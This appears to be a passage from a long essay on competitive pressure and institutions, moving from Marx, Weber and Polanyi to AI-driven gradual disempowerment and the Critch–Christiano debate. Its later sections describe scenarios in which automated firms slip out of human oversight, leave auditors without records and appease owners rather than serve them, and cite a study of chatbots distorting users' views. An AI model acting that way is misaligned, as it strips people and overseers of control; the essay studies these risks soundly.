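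Marx thought that competition only enforces these laws and that the drive for profit comes from capitalist production itself. He would therefore not have expected mill owners to treat workers kindly if they formed a cartel. He also saw a different pressure on workers, which is the subject of Mau (2021). Conquest and robbery helped to create a class of people without land or tools. After that, owners seldom needed violence. People took factory jobs under what Marx called "the mute compulsion of economic relations", because they had no other way to live.

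Weber (1905), in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, asked where the hard-driving owner came from. He describes cloth merchants who worked five or six hours a day and had plenty of time for their friends. Then a young man from one of the merchant families began to choose his weavers carefully, supervise them closely and sell more cloth at lower prices. The others had to do the same or go out of business. The example closely resembles that of the ten grocers, but Weber wanted to explain why the young man changed how he worked, since selection can spread a way of life only after someone has adopted it.

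Weber traced the pressure to work to the Puritan belief that steady work in a calling was a religious duty. By 1905 the pressure had outlasted the belief. "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling," he wrote; "we are forced to do so." Concern for material goods, which should have rested on the shoulders like a light cloak, had become an "iron cage". (The phrase comes from Talcott Parsons's 1930 English translation. Weber's German is closer to "a shell as hard as steel".) Weber did not claim to know how it would end. He thought new prophets might appear or old ideals revive, but otherwise he expected "mechanized petrification".

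Weber's history is open to doubt. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann argued in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009) that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer mainly because more of their people could read. But his argument about the iron cage doesn't depend on that history, because a merchant has to match his rival's prices whether the rival is driven by religion or ambition.

### Who pushes back

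Marx thought capital would ignore workers' health "unless under compulsion from society", and he recorded in detail how that compulsion developed. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833 limited children under 13 to eight hours a day and teenagers to twelve. But mills could start and stop each child's work at any time within a fifteen-hour day, so inspectors couldn't tell how long each one had worked.

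Some owners who had obeyed the Act then complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who hadn't. Given the payoff table, one would expect this of a firm that keeps the safeguard while its rival drops it. An 1844 law closed the loophole by counting every child's hours from when the first child started work in the morning, as shown on a public clock. An 1847 law limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day from the following year. Men's hours had already begun to fall too, since most mills couldn't run without the women and children.

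In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) turned episodes like this into a general theory of a "double movement", in which markets expand and society moves to protect itself from them. He thought the trouble came from treating labour, land and money as ordinary goods. Unsold umbrellas can sit in a warehouse, but people who can't sell their labour still have to eat. Societies responded with factory laws to protect workers and tariffs on farm goods to protect the countryside.

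Business also needed protection, in its case from falling prices. Suppose a mill earns £100, pays £60 in wages and £30 on its debts, and keeps £10. If gold becomes scarce and all prices fall by 15%, the mill earns £85 but still owes £30. It keeps £4 if wages also fall by 15%, to £51, and loses £5 if they stay at £60. The mill's profit can fall this way even if it is run as well as before, so Polanyi counts central banks, which manage the supply of money, as part of the same defence.

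Polanyi thought that traders "had no organ to sense the dangers" to rivers, families and neighbourhoods, because such damage did not affect profits. Workers and landowners noticed the damage sooner and spoke for wider interests, sometimes without meaning to. But protection also interfered with the markets on which jobs depended. When labour relied on its power in the state and employers relied on their power in industry, neither could govern, and Polanyi blamed that deadlock for fascism.

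An essay in The New York Review of Books prefers Polanyi's account to Marx's expectation of a workers' revolution. But Polanyi was writing after the event, and the decades after 1945 fit neither man's theory well. Rich countries combined markets with welfare states, grew quickly and stayed fairly stable. Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, argues that theories of capitalism's self-destruction leave out the ways it preserves itself, from the first factory laws to social insurance and policies against recessions.

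It is often hard to tell whether a protective law serves society or only its sponsors. A tariff on grain, for example, keeps farmers on the land but makes bread more expensive in the towns. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups in which each member has little at stake, which is a reason to expect the sponsors of such laws to do well.

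A sugar quota might cost each of 10 million households €12 a year and bring each of 1,000 growers €80,000. The households would lose €120 million and the growers would gain €80 million, leaving the country €40 million worse off. A household that spent €100 on a successful campaign against the quota would lose money that year, while a grower could fund a €50,000 campaign for it alone and still come out ahead.

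Olson's *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) adds that such groups accumulate in countries that stay stable for a long time. A group whose members earn 1% of the national income bears only about 1% of the damage it does, so it can profit from a favour worth €1 million even if the favour costs the country almost €100 million. A union federation whose members earn a third of the national income would lose from the same favour if it cost the country more than €3 million, so Olson had more hope for broad organisations than for narrow ones. He used the theory to explain why Germany and Japan, where defeat had broken up the old groups, grew faster than Britain after the war. This is weak evidence, because countries rebuilding after a war tend to grow fast anyway.

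Olson's work belongs to the field of public choice, whose theorists assume that politicians, officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests as shoppers and firms do. These theorists usually argue that there is too little competition, because governments hand out monopolies, quotas and licences that keep rivals out. But rivals also compete hard for those privileges. In a standard model by Gordon Tullock, n equal rivals for a licence worth V each spend V(n − 1)/n² trying to get it. Ten rivals for a €100 million licence would each spend €9 million, or €90 million in total, competing for a privilege that may not benefit the public at all.

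### Selection or copying

Marx and Weber describe people who change their ways under pressure. Two schools of sociology that began in 1977 disagree about how much organisations really change.

Hannan and Freeman (1977), in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, proposed studying organisations much as biologists study species. Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, explain that this approach rests on how hard it is for organisations to change. An organisation has money tied up in equipment and specialised staff, managers with positions to defend, and a history that justifies what it already does. Outsiders also prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for themselves, which is easier if their structure stays the same. Industries therefore change mostly because old organisations close and new ones open, a process of selection that Hannan calls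 "a prime motor of population change".

Organisations of a new kind help one another at first, because each addition makes the kind look more normal. Later they mainly compete for the same members, customers or money. A simple way to write this sets the rate at which new ones appear at

k·exp(aN − bN²),

where N is the number that already exist and k, a and b are positive constants. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.00005, the rate peaks when there are 200 organisations, at about seven times its starting level, and is back where it began at 400. Hannan and Freeman found a rise and fall of this kind among American labour unions. Critics objected that they had counted unions without ever measuring whether people regarded unions as normal.

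The school's work on breweries is a problem for Alexander's rule that competition strips away everything it can. Big brewers compete for the mass market, where size is an advantage. As they merge and grow, they neglect unusual tastes, and small brewers that cater to those tastes open more often and fail less. Tougher competition in the middle of a market can bring back things that the large firms gave up, if someone will pay for them. Reliability doesn't guarantee good values either, since a cigarette maker can be as reliable as a hospital.

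DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, take up Weber's image but argue that the engine of bureaucracy has moved "from the competitive marketplace to the state and the professions". Organisations in an established field grow alike, without necessarily becoming more efficient, because laws and funders require conformity, managers who are unsure what works copy others, and professionals learn the same methods in training.

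The two schools emphasise different terms of the Price equation. Hannan and Freeman expect most change to come from differences in growth and survival, while DiMaggio and Powell expect it to come mostly from organisations changing their own conduct. There is evidence for both. Haveman and David report that changing usually harms organisations that are doing well, though it may help those doing badly. They also report that early adopters of a new structure or practice tend to have a problem for it to solve, whereas later ones often adopt it because others have. For example, as quality-management programmes spread among American hospitals, more hospitals took the standard package instead of fitting the programme to their needs.

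Permanent employment in Japan shows how the two processes can combine. Large firms had long promised to keep their staff. Poor results led some to break the promise, and the more firms did so, the faster the rest followed. Competition may have started the cuts, but firms that cut staff later also faced less disgrace. Concern for legitimacy had previously protected workers, so it can either preserve a value or help to undo it. This flexibility is also a weakness of the theory, because, as Haveman and David complain, if "institutionalisation" explains both stability and change, it explains nothing.

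### Does commerce supply its own morals?

Friedrich Hayek applied selection to rules, which are institutions in Douglass North's sense. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that respect for property, contracts and honest dealing spread because groups that had these rules outgrew other groups or attracted imitators. People who followed these rules seldom knew why they worked. Hayek therefore expected inherited rules to contain more knowledge than any planner could have, and warned against replacing them wholesale. He did not say that a rule was good because it had survived.

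Hayek's mechanism runs into difficulty when a rule helps the group but puts those who keep it at a disadvantage. Suppose village A has 80 honest traders and 20 cheats, and village B has 20 honest traders and 80 cheats. Honesty attracts business to the whole village, so honest traders increase by 40% in A and 10% in B, while cheats increase by 50% in A and 20% in B. A now has 112 honest traders and 30 cheats, and B has 22 and 96. The honest share has fallen in both villages but has risen from 50% to 51.5% overall, because A grew more. If nothing else changes, cheats will eventually take over both villages. The mechanism therefore works only if honest villages punish cheats or new villages keep forming around honest people.

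Many eighteenth-century writers thought commerce improved people's conduct with little help. Montesquieu wrote that "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle". Hirschman found few explanations of how it did so. The fullest came from a merchants' handbook, first published in 1704, which says that a trader avoids vice, or at least hides it, for fear of losing his credit. Two firms that keep a safeguard year after year to protect their future profits behave similarly.

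The sociologist Georg Simmel added that rivals have to study the people they hope to win over, so competition often achieves "what usually only love can do". His point also applies to the New York garages, though their attention to drivers did not make the air cleaner for other people.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues found some support for the view that commerce makes people gentler in a 2010 study of fifteen societies, from hunter-gatherers to wage earners. People in communities that bought more of their food offered strangers fairer shares of a sum of money. It is less clear whether markets made them fairer or fair people trade more easily.

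The opposite view, which Hirschman calls the self-destruction thesis, holds that markets depend on honesty and restraint inherited from older religious morality, but gradually erode both. The prisoner's dilemma seemed to support this view. If pure self-interest leads to disaster and disaster hasn't come, people must still be following older norms, which might not last. This argument leaves out the possibility that trade itself creates such norms. Other critics have blamed a country's troubles on commerce too weak to displace its aristocrats. Hirschman complains that proponents of these views contradicted one another for two centuries and hardly noticed.

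He also explains why economists rarely used the gentle-commerce argument, even though it favored markets. Under perfect competition, buyers and sellers are anonymous and have nothing to negotiate, so they form no ties. The conditions that the first welfare theorem assumes would therefore remove most of what was supposed to make traders considerate.

### Where the accounts part ways

| | What competes | What spreads | What restrains it | What it predicts |
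|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marx** | Owners of capital | Longer and harder work | Laws won by workers | Crises, then revolution |
| **Weber** | Businesses and workers | Disciplined pursuit of gain | Perhaps new or revived ideals | Possibly petrification |
| **Polanyi** | Buyers and sellers, including of labour and land | Market pricing | Protective laws and associations | Political deadlock |
| **Hannan and Freeman** | Organisations that need the same resources | Reliable, slow-changing forms | Crowding and separate niches | Turnover more than reform |
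| **DiMaggio and Powell** | Organisations that seek acceptance | Approved practices | Whatever law and professions forbid | Similarity without efficiency |
| **Olson and public choice** | Interest groups | Privileges | Open markets and broad organisations | Slower growth in stable countries |
| **Hayek** | Groups with different rules | Rules that help groups grow | Inherited law and custom | Survival of useful rules |
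| **Gentle commerce** | Sellers | Honesty and attentiveness | Fear for one's reputation | Milder manners |

The accounts disagree most about what would happen if competition stopped. Suppose a government gives one bus company a monopoly. A public choice economist would expect higher fares and a large budget for lobbying. DiMaggio and Powell would expect the company to go on adopting whatever regulators and consultants approve of. Marx would expect it to go on pressing its drivers for more work. Alexander's theory implies some relief, because the company could be generous without losing business to rivals. American banks promoted more women after they lost their protection from competitors, which is closer to what public choice economists would predict, though the garages are better evidence for Alexander.

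### What writing on multipolar traps adds

Much of the recent writing on multipolar traps repeats older ideas. Weber described cloth merchants who gave up their free time to keep up with one another, and Marx argued that decent owners could do little alone. The newer writers put the argument in a general form that does not need a theory of capitalism. The same payoff table can describe mill owners, scientists or two socialist states in an arms race. A payoff table also makes it easier to tell whether all the rivals would gain from a binding agreement, which Marx and Polanyi often leave unclear.

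But a payoff table doesn't show how its payoffs came about, and in the mills they were partly the result of politics. Owners could wear workers out because replacements were cheap, and replacements were cheap partly because the state helped supply them. Marx reports that in 1834 manufacturers asked the Poor Law Commissioners to send them the "surplus-population" of the farming districts. With the Commissioners' consent, agents listed people who needed work, and an office in Manchester sent those people to the mills. A table of the owners' profits also leaves out the mill workers, who had the most to lose.

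Alexander does discuss enforcement, but he calls it coordination. That word fits the owners who wanted Parliament to bind their rivals as well as themselves, but it fits the ten-hour law less well, because workers forced that law on owners who mostly did not want it. Most of the workers could not vote, and they also needed allies. Some of these were Tory landowners, who had just lost their tariff on imported grain to a campaign led by manufacturers and, according to Marx, were eager for revenge.

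## What changes when AI directs or replaces human action?

Most of Lancashire's mill workers could not vote in the 1840s, but the mills depended on their labor. In August 1842 strikers went from mill to mill pulling the plugs out of steam boilers, and much of the county's industry stopped. They lost that strike, but owners and ministers knew the workers could strike again.

Institutions have always needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and people can withhold what an institution needs by quitting, striking, shopping elsewhere, voting for someone else, leaking a document or ignoring an order. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Two of Alexander's four restraints partly depend on this need, because exhausted workers produce little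 and a firm or party usually has to please customers or voters to win.

Refusal doesn't always serve good ends. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but they can also refuse to protect a minority from a mob. Refusal also achieves less where replacements are cheap, as they were in the mills Marx described, and AI could become a cheap replacement for almost everyone at once.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

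In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), the AI researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system tried to seize power. They judge all three mostly by how well each gives people what they want now. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
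2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The rest comes from the fact that these systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Some institutions already profit from things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those profits more effectively.
5. Economic power can buy political and cultural influence, so a failure in one system spreads to the others.
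6. If all the systems drift in this way, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. People mostly make things for other people, and they spend their wages on what others make. If AI did the work, wages would shrink. Unless owners or governments passed on the proceeds, most people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to provide what those people wanted.

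This could happen while people grew richer. Suppose households account for €70 of every €100 spent in an economy. The economy then grows tenfold, mainly because AI-run firms buy computers, power and services from one another, while household spending only doubles. Households now spend €140 out of €1,000. They can afford twice as much of anything whose price has stayed the same. But the supply of land has not grown, and if every buyer spends the same fraction of its budget on land, households' share of the land falls from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people live well but matter less, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They think competition for land, energy and raw materials is one way people could move from the first to the second.

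States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials and judges who apply the law. In Tilly's history, rulers bargained with their subjects because they needed money and men. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to bargain with its citizens. If it could watch and disperse crowds with machines, it would not have to worry that troops might refuse orders, as the Alpha unit did. And if AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need another AI system to explain it to them. Rivalry pushes governments to replace people with AI, since a state that keeps people in charge of defence or planning may fall behind one that does not.

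The cultural part of the argument depends on selection. Customs, songs and ideologies have always spread from person to person, so one that ruined its followers usually died out with them. That limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems produced and passed on by themselves. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies would then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and one chatbot is weak evidence for a theory of culture, but it is an example of a pattern that lasted because machines could easily reproduce it.

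These systems can correct one another, as when a government regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same links. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both politicians and public attitudes to smoking. A remedy can also move the problem to another system. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If it restricts AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what people may read.

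The conclusion needs at least five premises:

- AI becomes cheaper or better than people in nearly every role, including those of officials, soldiers and managers.
- Competition is fierce enough that institutions which keep people in those roles lose out.
- Institutions serve people largely because they need them.
- Votes, laws and property rights will not protect people once that need has gone.
- People do not organise in time to stop the process.

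Recent progress in AI has made the premise about capability more plausible. The premise about competition can be doubted for the same reason as Alexander's general rule, since many institutions have slack and could afford to keep employing people. There is a separate dispute about whether owners would keep control through AI systems that obey them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the premise that people will not organise. He points out that in the scenario he criticises, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements for and against AI, countries that diverge, and trends that reverse. He also thinks that the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. Polanyi's double movement is an obvious precedent, but the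 workers he described could strike, and automation would weaken that power. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but no particular reason to expect it to succeed.

### Three ways to hand over action

AI can tell an institution's people what to do, do the work in their place, or set the institution's strategy. An insurance company might go through all three.

Suppose an insurer employs 500 people to settle claims after floods and fires, and gives them software that reads each claim and recommends a payment. A handler can still pay a widower whose form arrived a day late, but the software logs the exception and a manager asks about it. After a year, most handlers accept nearly every recommendation. They can still strike, quit or talk to a newspaper, but they have lost the discretion that let them soften a bad rule. Competition favours the change because a firm whose staff follow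 the software settles claims faster, makes fewer costly exceptions and can hire less experienced people.

People can follow an AI's advice without anyone imposing it on them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that a user might come away with a distorted picture of reality or act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. Users gave higher ratings to conversations that carried more of this risk. A company that competes for users' approval therefore has some reason to tolerate the risk, at least if users do not come to regret the advice.

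Shared advice also makes refusals less independent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to its many parts failing in unrelated ways. Suppose ten officials must all cooperate to carry out an unlawful order, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten follow one AI system that has a 20% chance of advising refusal, the chance is 20%. A system that nearly always advised refusal would block the order more reliably than ten officials deciding independently, so the outcome would depend heavily on who trained the system and how.

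The insurer may next let an AI system settle the claims and keep only 20 people for difficult cases. Customers might well gain, since a payment could arrive in a minute instead of a month. But a strike by 20 people would hardly matter, and if the company underpaid flood victims, there might be no clerk who knew and could tell a reporter.

The insurer may save money by switching to AI even if the AI costs more than a handler takes home. Suppose a handler costs the company €50,000 a year, including €18,000 in taxes and social contributions, and the AI service costs €40,000. The company saves €10,000 by switching, although the handler takes home only €32,000. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists this unequal tax treatment of people and machines among the pressures to automate, along with the ease of copying an AI system that works.

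Replacement can also hurt the firms that carry it out. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that a firm which lays off workers ignores the customers other firms lose as a result. In a hypothetical town with a hundred firms, each could save €200,000 a year by replacing its staff. The staff of any one firm would then spend less, which would cost the hundred firms €300,000 in profit, or €3,000 each. A firm that acts alone gains €197,000, but if all of them do it, each saves €200,000 and loses €300,000. The firms end up worse off only if nobody else makes up the lost spending, and the owners, or workers in new jobs, might do so.

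Australia's welfare agency provided an early example of what is lost when software replaces officials' checks, though the software was far simpler than today's AI. Staff had checked about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year by hand. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, a computer averaged people's yearly income over fortnights, treated any mismatch as a debt, and at its height sent about 20,000 letters a week. Many of the debts did not exist. It took critics years of campaigning and court action to stop the scheme, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million.

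Finally, the insurer's directors may ask an AI system which towns to insure. It recommends dropping those most likely to flood. The directors can refuse, but they then have to explain to shareholders why they chose a lower profit. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines boards that go against their AI systems' advice and see the share price plummet. Such pressure could weaken the restraint that comes from directors' own judgement, because they could otherwise choose to spend the company's slack on something besides growth.

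Rivals that grew slightly faster would need decades to displace a company that kept humans making its decisions. Shareholders could replace its directors within months, so the pressure to hand decisions to AI would come mostly from investors. A defence minister has less time, because an enemy may act before human staff have finished reading the reports.

Strategy also depends on what the AI system is told to maximise. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform and then quarterly revenue for investors. A system told to raise revenue can do so by keeping people scrolling for longer than they would like. Human managers pursue the same figures, but some have children who use the platform, which may give them a personal reason to hold back.

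### States that live from oil

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, meaning income far above the cost of production, usually from oil. They offer a rough test of the claim that states listen to their people less when they need them less.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. One work it cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil has a clear negative effect on democracy. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and still pay for patronage, so people have less reason to demand a say in government and more to lose if they do.

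The main challenge came from Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which found no sign that oil held democracy back. Oil-rich dictatorships might have been dictatorships even without oil, so the paper compared each country with itself over time, using data that went back as far as 1800.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often, or about five times as often if only the larger producers are counted as oil countries. Andersen and Ross attribute this change to a shift in who received the profits. Until the late 1960s, seven large foreign companies took most of the profit from oil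 outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the profits began to go to rulers.

The timing fits the theory well, but other things changed around 1980 too. Democracy soon spread through Latin America and eastern Europe but not through the Middle East, which had much of the world's oil. Six of the eleven countries that were significant oil producers in 1960 and remained so are on the Persian Gulf. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that particular events in the Middle East and North Africa produced what others have mistaken for a worldwide pattern. Ross has a better answer to the suspicion that bad government leads countries to pump more oil, which is that investors avoid badly governed countries, so those countries tend to find and produce less.

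Even if Ross is right, the finding is about dictatorships that last, and the argument about AI also depends on democracies decaying. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is. People who lose political influence also don't have to become poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, wrongly names Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both are rich by world standards, and their rulers have spent heavily on subsidies and public jobs.

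It is also unclear whether most governments would receive much of the income from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that a state can tax robots within its borders, but a foreign company can license its AI there and record the profit elsewhere. In that model, a robot tax misses the most durable profits, though a levy aimed at AI profits can reach them. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 European Union countries, which tax labour more heavily than capital. When public services grow with demand, automating more of the public sector strains budgets in all but two of these countries, because income shifts from wages to lightly taxed capital. The model assumes full employment, so large job losses would make the strain worse.

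A country that buys its AI from abroad may therefore resemble an oil producer before nationalisation, when the profits went to foreign companies. Its government would still need its citizens' taxes, but the citizens would have less income to tax. A country that is home to the leading AI companies and taxes them successfully would more closely resemble a modern oil state.

The comparison with oil is too mild in another respect, because oil states still need people to run the wells, offices and barracks. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's production and helped to bring down the Shah, whose government depended largely on oil revenue. A state whose AI systems also did the pumping and policing would not face the danger of such a strike.

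### How well institutions served people before AI

Critics can also object to the first step of the argument by questioning whether institutions ever served people's interests. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared public opinion with American policy on 1,779 questions. It found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for what the rich and organised groups wanted. Later researchers noted that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine tenths of those questions, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. So the middle class usually got what it wanted, though perhaps because the rich wanted it too.

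80,000 Hours answers that societies have served people on the whole, despite wars and pollution. It points out that the human population has grown and that people have become richer and live longer. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks people have nothing to lose, but it does not show that institutions served people because the institutions needed them.

Slaves and pensioners complicate the link between being needed and being treated well. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour and used violence to get it, so need can be a reason to coerce people as well as to please them. AI could remove some reasons for coercion, for instance if a state that fights with drones no longer has to conscript eighteen-year-olds. Few pensioners work, yet pensions are the largest item of social spending in most rich countries. Pensioners vote and have savings, and younger people have reason to support them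 because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. This suggests that people can do well without being useful to employers as long as elections and family ties still matter. But in every country with generous pensions, other people still work and pay taxes, so nobody has yet tried this with a whole population.

### How far delegation had gone by 2026

Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe how more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing used generative AI in its first three years. Their group at MIT interviewed managers, technical staff and workers. By January 2026 about half of American workers said they used AI, but in these companies it had mostly changed what people did, and Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs linked to it. Doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients, and lawyers reviewed documents that AI had searched.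 AI agents arrived near the end of the study and brought only gradual change, usually with a person on hand for cases they could not resolve.

People also kept control of strategy, at least over how AI was used. At one large insurer, staff proposed more than 300 uses for AI in 2023, and the company implemented about thirty. A committee reviewed the proposals for their financial effects and their fit with regulations and the insurer's own principles.

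Competition did push these companies, mostly through fear. Many had led their industries for decades and began experimenting quickly because they worried that a newcomer with AI might overtake them. This resembles Mowshowitz's point that firms often give way to competition before they have to. Some of the pressure came from their own employees. Several of Armstrong and Shah's companies bought approved tools because they assumed that staff were already using unapproved ones. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports another MIT study, which found that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions.

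A supervisor can still refuse an action, but only if she notices it. Someone who has to review 400 actions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that people may stop paying attention when an AI agent keeps asking for approval. They add that long reliance on automation may erode the skills that supervision requires. Some of the MIT group's companies took precautions. One used AI to sort customers' questions but sent prewritten answers, because it could not predict what the AI would write.

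The effect on jobs is harder to determine. Companies have slowed their hiring of junior programmers, but Armstrong and Shah cannot tell whether this reflects what AI already does or what managers expect it to do. If managers' expectations are the cause, the slowdown fits a step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which firms stop training people for work they think machines will soon take over. Customer service is weaker evidence, since job advertisements there began to fall a year before ChatGPT appeared.

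The sample also leans towards slow change because it consists of established firms with large workforces. Armstrong and Shah acknowledge that the bigger shift may come from new companies that organise work differently. In Price equation terms, they measured how existing firms changed, but not whether firms with few employees were outgrowing them.

Broader surveys suggest that firms that held back from using AI had not yet lost much. Columbia SIPA (2026), a report from Columbia University's school of public affairs, cites figures showing that 88% of organisations used AI in some way but 81% saw no measurable effect on profits. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, companies estimated that AI raised their productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. Most firms could survive a gap of that size, though gains may be much larger in fields such as software. The Columbia report also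 found less change in heavily regulated and unionised workplaces, as one would expect if people there could still refuse it.

Governments are also adopting AI. Britain gave an AI assistant to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate trial at its Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at eleven federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These counts give little idea of how much authority officials have handed over to AI, because a tool that transcribes meetings counts the same as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit.

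## Can people lose control if every AI system obeys its owner?

If an insurer uses an AI system to choose which towns it covers, its directors can still tell the system to stop. Much AI safety research tries to ensure this. An AI system is aligned, in the usual sense, if it does what its developer or user intends. If every system were aligned, one might expect people to keep control of the economy through the firms they own. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano debated this at length in 2021, and much of their disagreement remains unresolved.

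### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a scenario in which management software reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Before long, the software directs the staff itself. Firms with human managers take longer to close deals and fall behind. The most automated firms, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web, and it eventually no longer depends on firms outside it.

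Few people object at first, because workers leave with generous retirement packages and goods become very cheap. Competition law doesn't help, because it is hard to show that consumers have been harmed. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are bad for them, they depend on those companies for their basic needs and can no longer stop them. Production then uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

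Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and every version ends the same way. In the bank version, regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. Some countries ask for less, attract the firms and boom, and stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance.

He calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one part of it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still gets there. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than hers alone.

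Competitive pressure keeps the production web going. If a government shut down the most automated firm, or engineers gave it a perfectly considerate AI system, its rivals would take over its customers and continue as before. Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure and find ways for firms to cooperate, in addition to aligning each system. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

The restaurant example shows what he means by robustness, but it may make the process look more robust than it is, because the walkers all want to reach the restaurant, whereas the firms' owners would supposedly be glad to stop. The story also assumes that firms quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. One reviewer, who otherwise admired the post, objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Mowshowitz's point about slack applies here too.

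### When would an aligned firm turn against its owners?

In a discussion under the post, Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, accepted much of the economics. He agreed that an aligned firm would also automate, join the network and produce about as much as it could. But he asked when it would start to use its resources against its shareholders. If oxygen ran short, an aligned system would work as hard to secure it for its owners as it did to build factories. Long before that, it would have told the board where things were heading. So Critch's disaster seemed to require systems that can predict what their owners would want but don't act on it. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, raised the same objection.

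Christiano also doubted that owners who cared only about growth would gain much ground. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99% of their income, and one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on making people's lives better. He reckoned that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, her share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the loss is smaller than that:

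10,000^(0.95/0.99) / 10,000 ≈ 0.69

She would keep 69% of her original share and be about 6,900 times richer. He pointed out that taxes and wars shift far more wealth than this.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. If a system gets 99.99% of its decisions right and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without an error. This is a fair warning, but a wrong decision is seldom a disaster, and a board can usually correct one it notices, so the danger is in errors that nobody notices.

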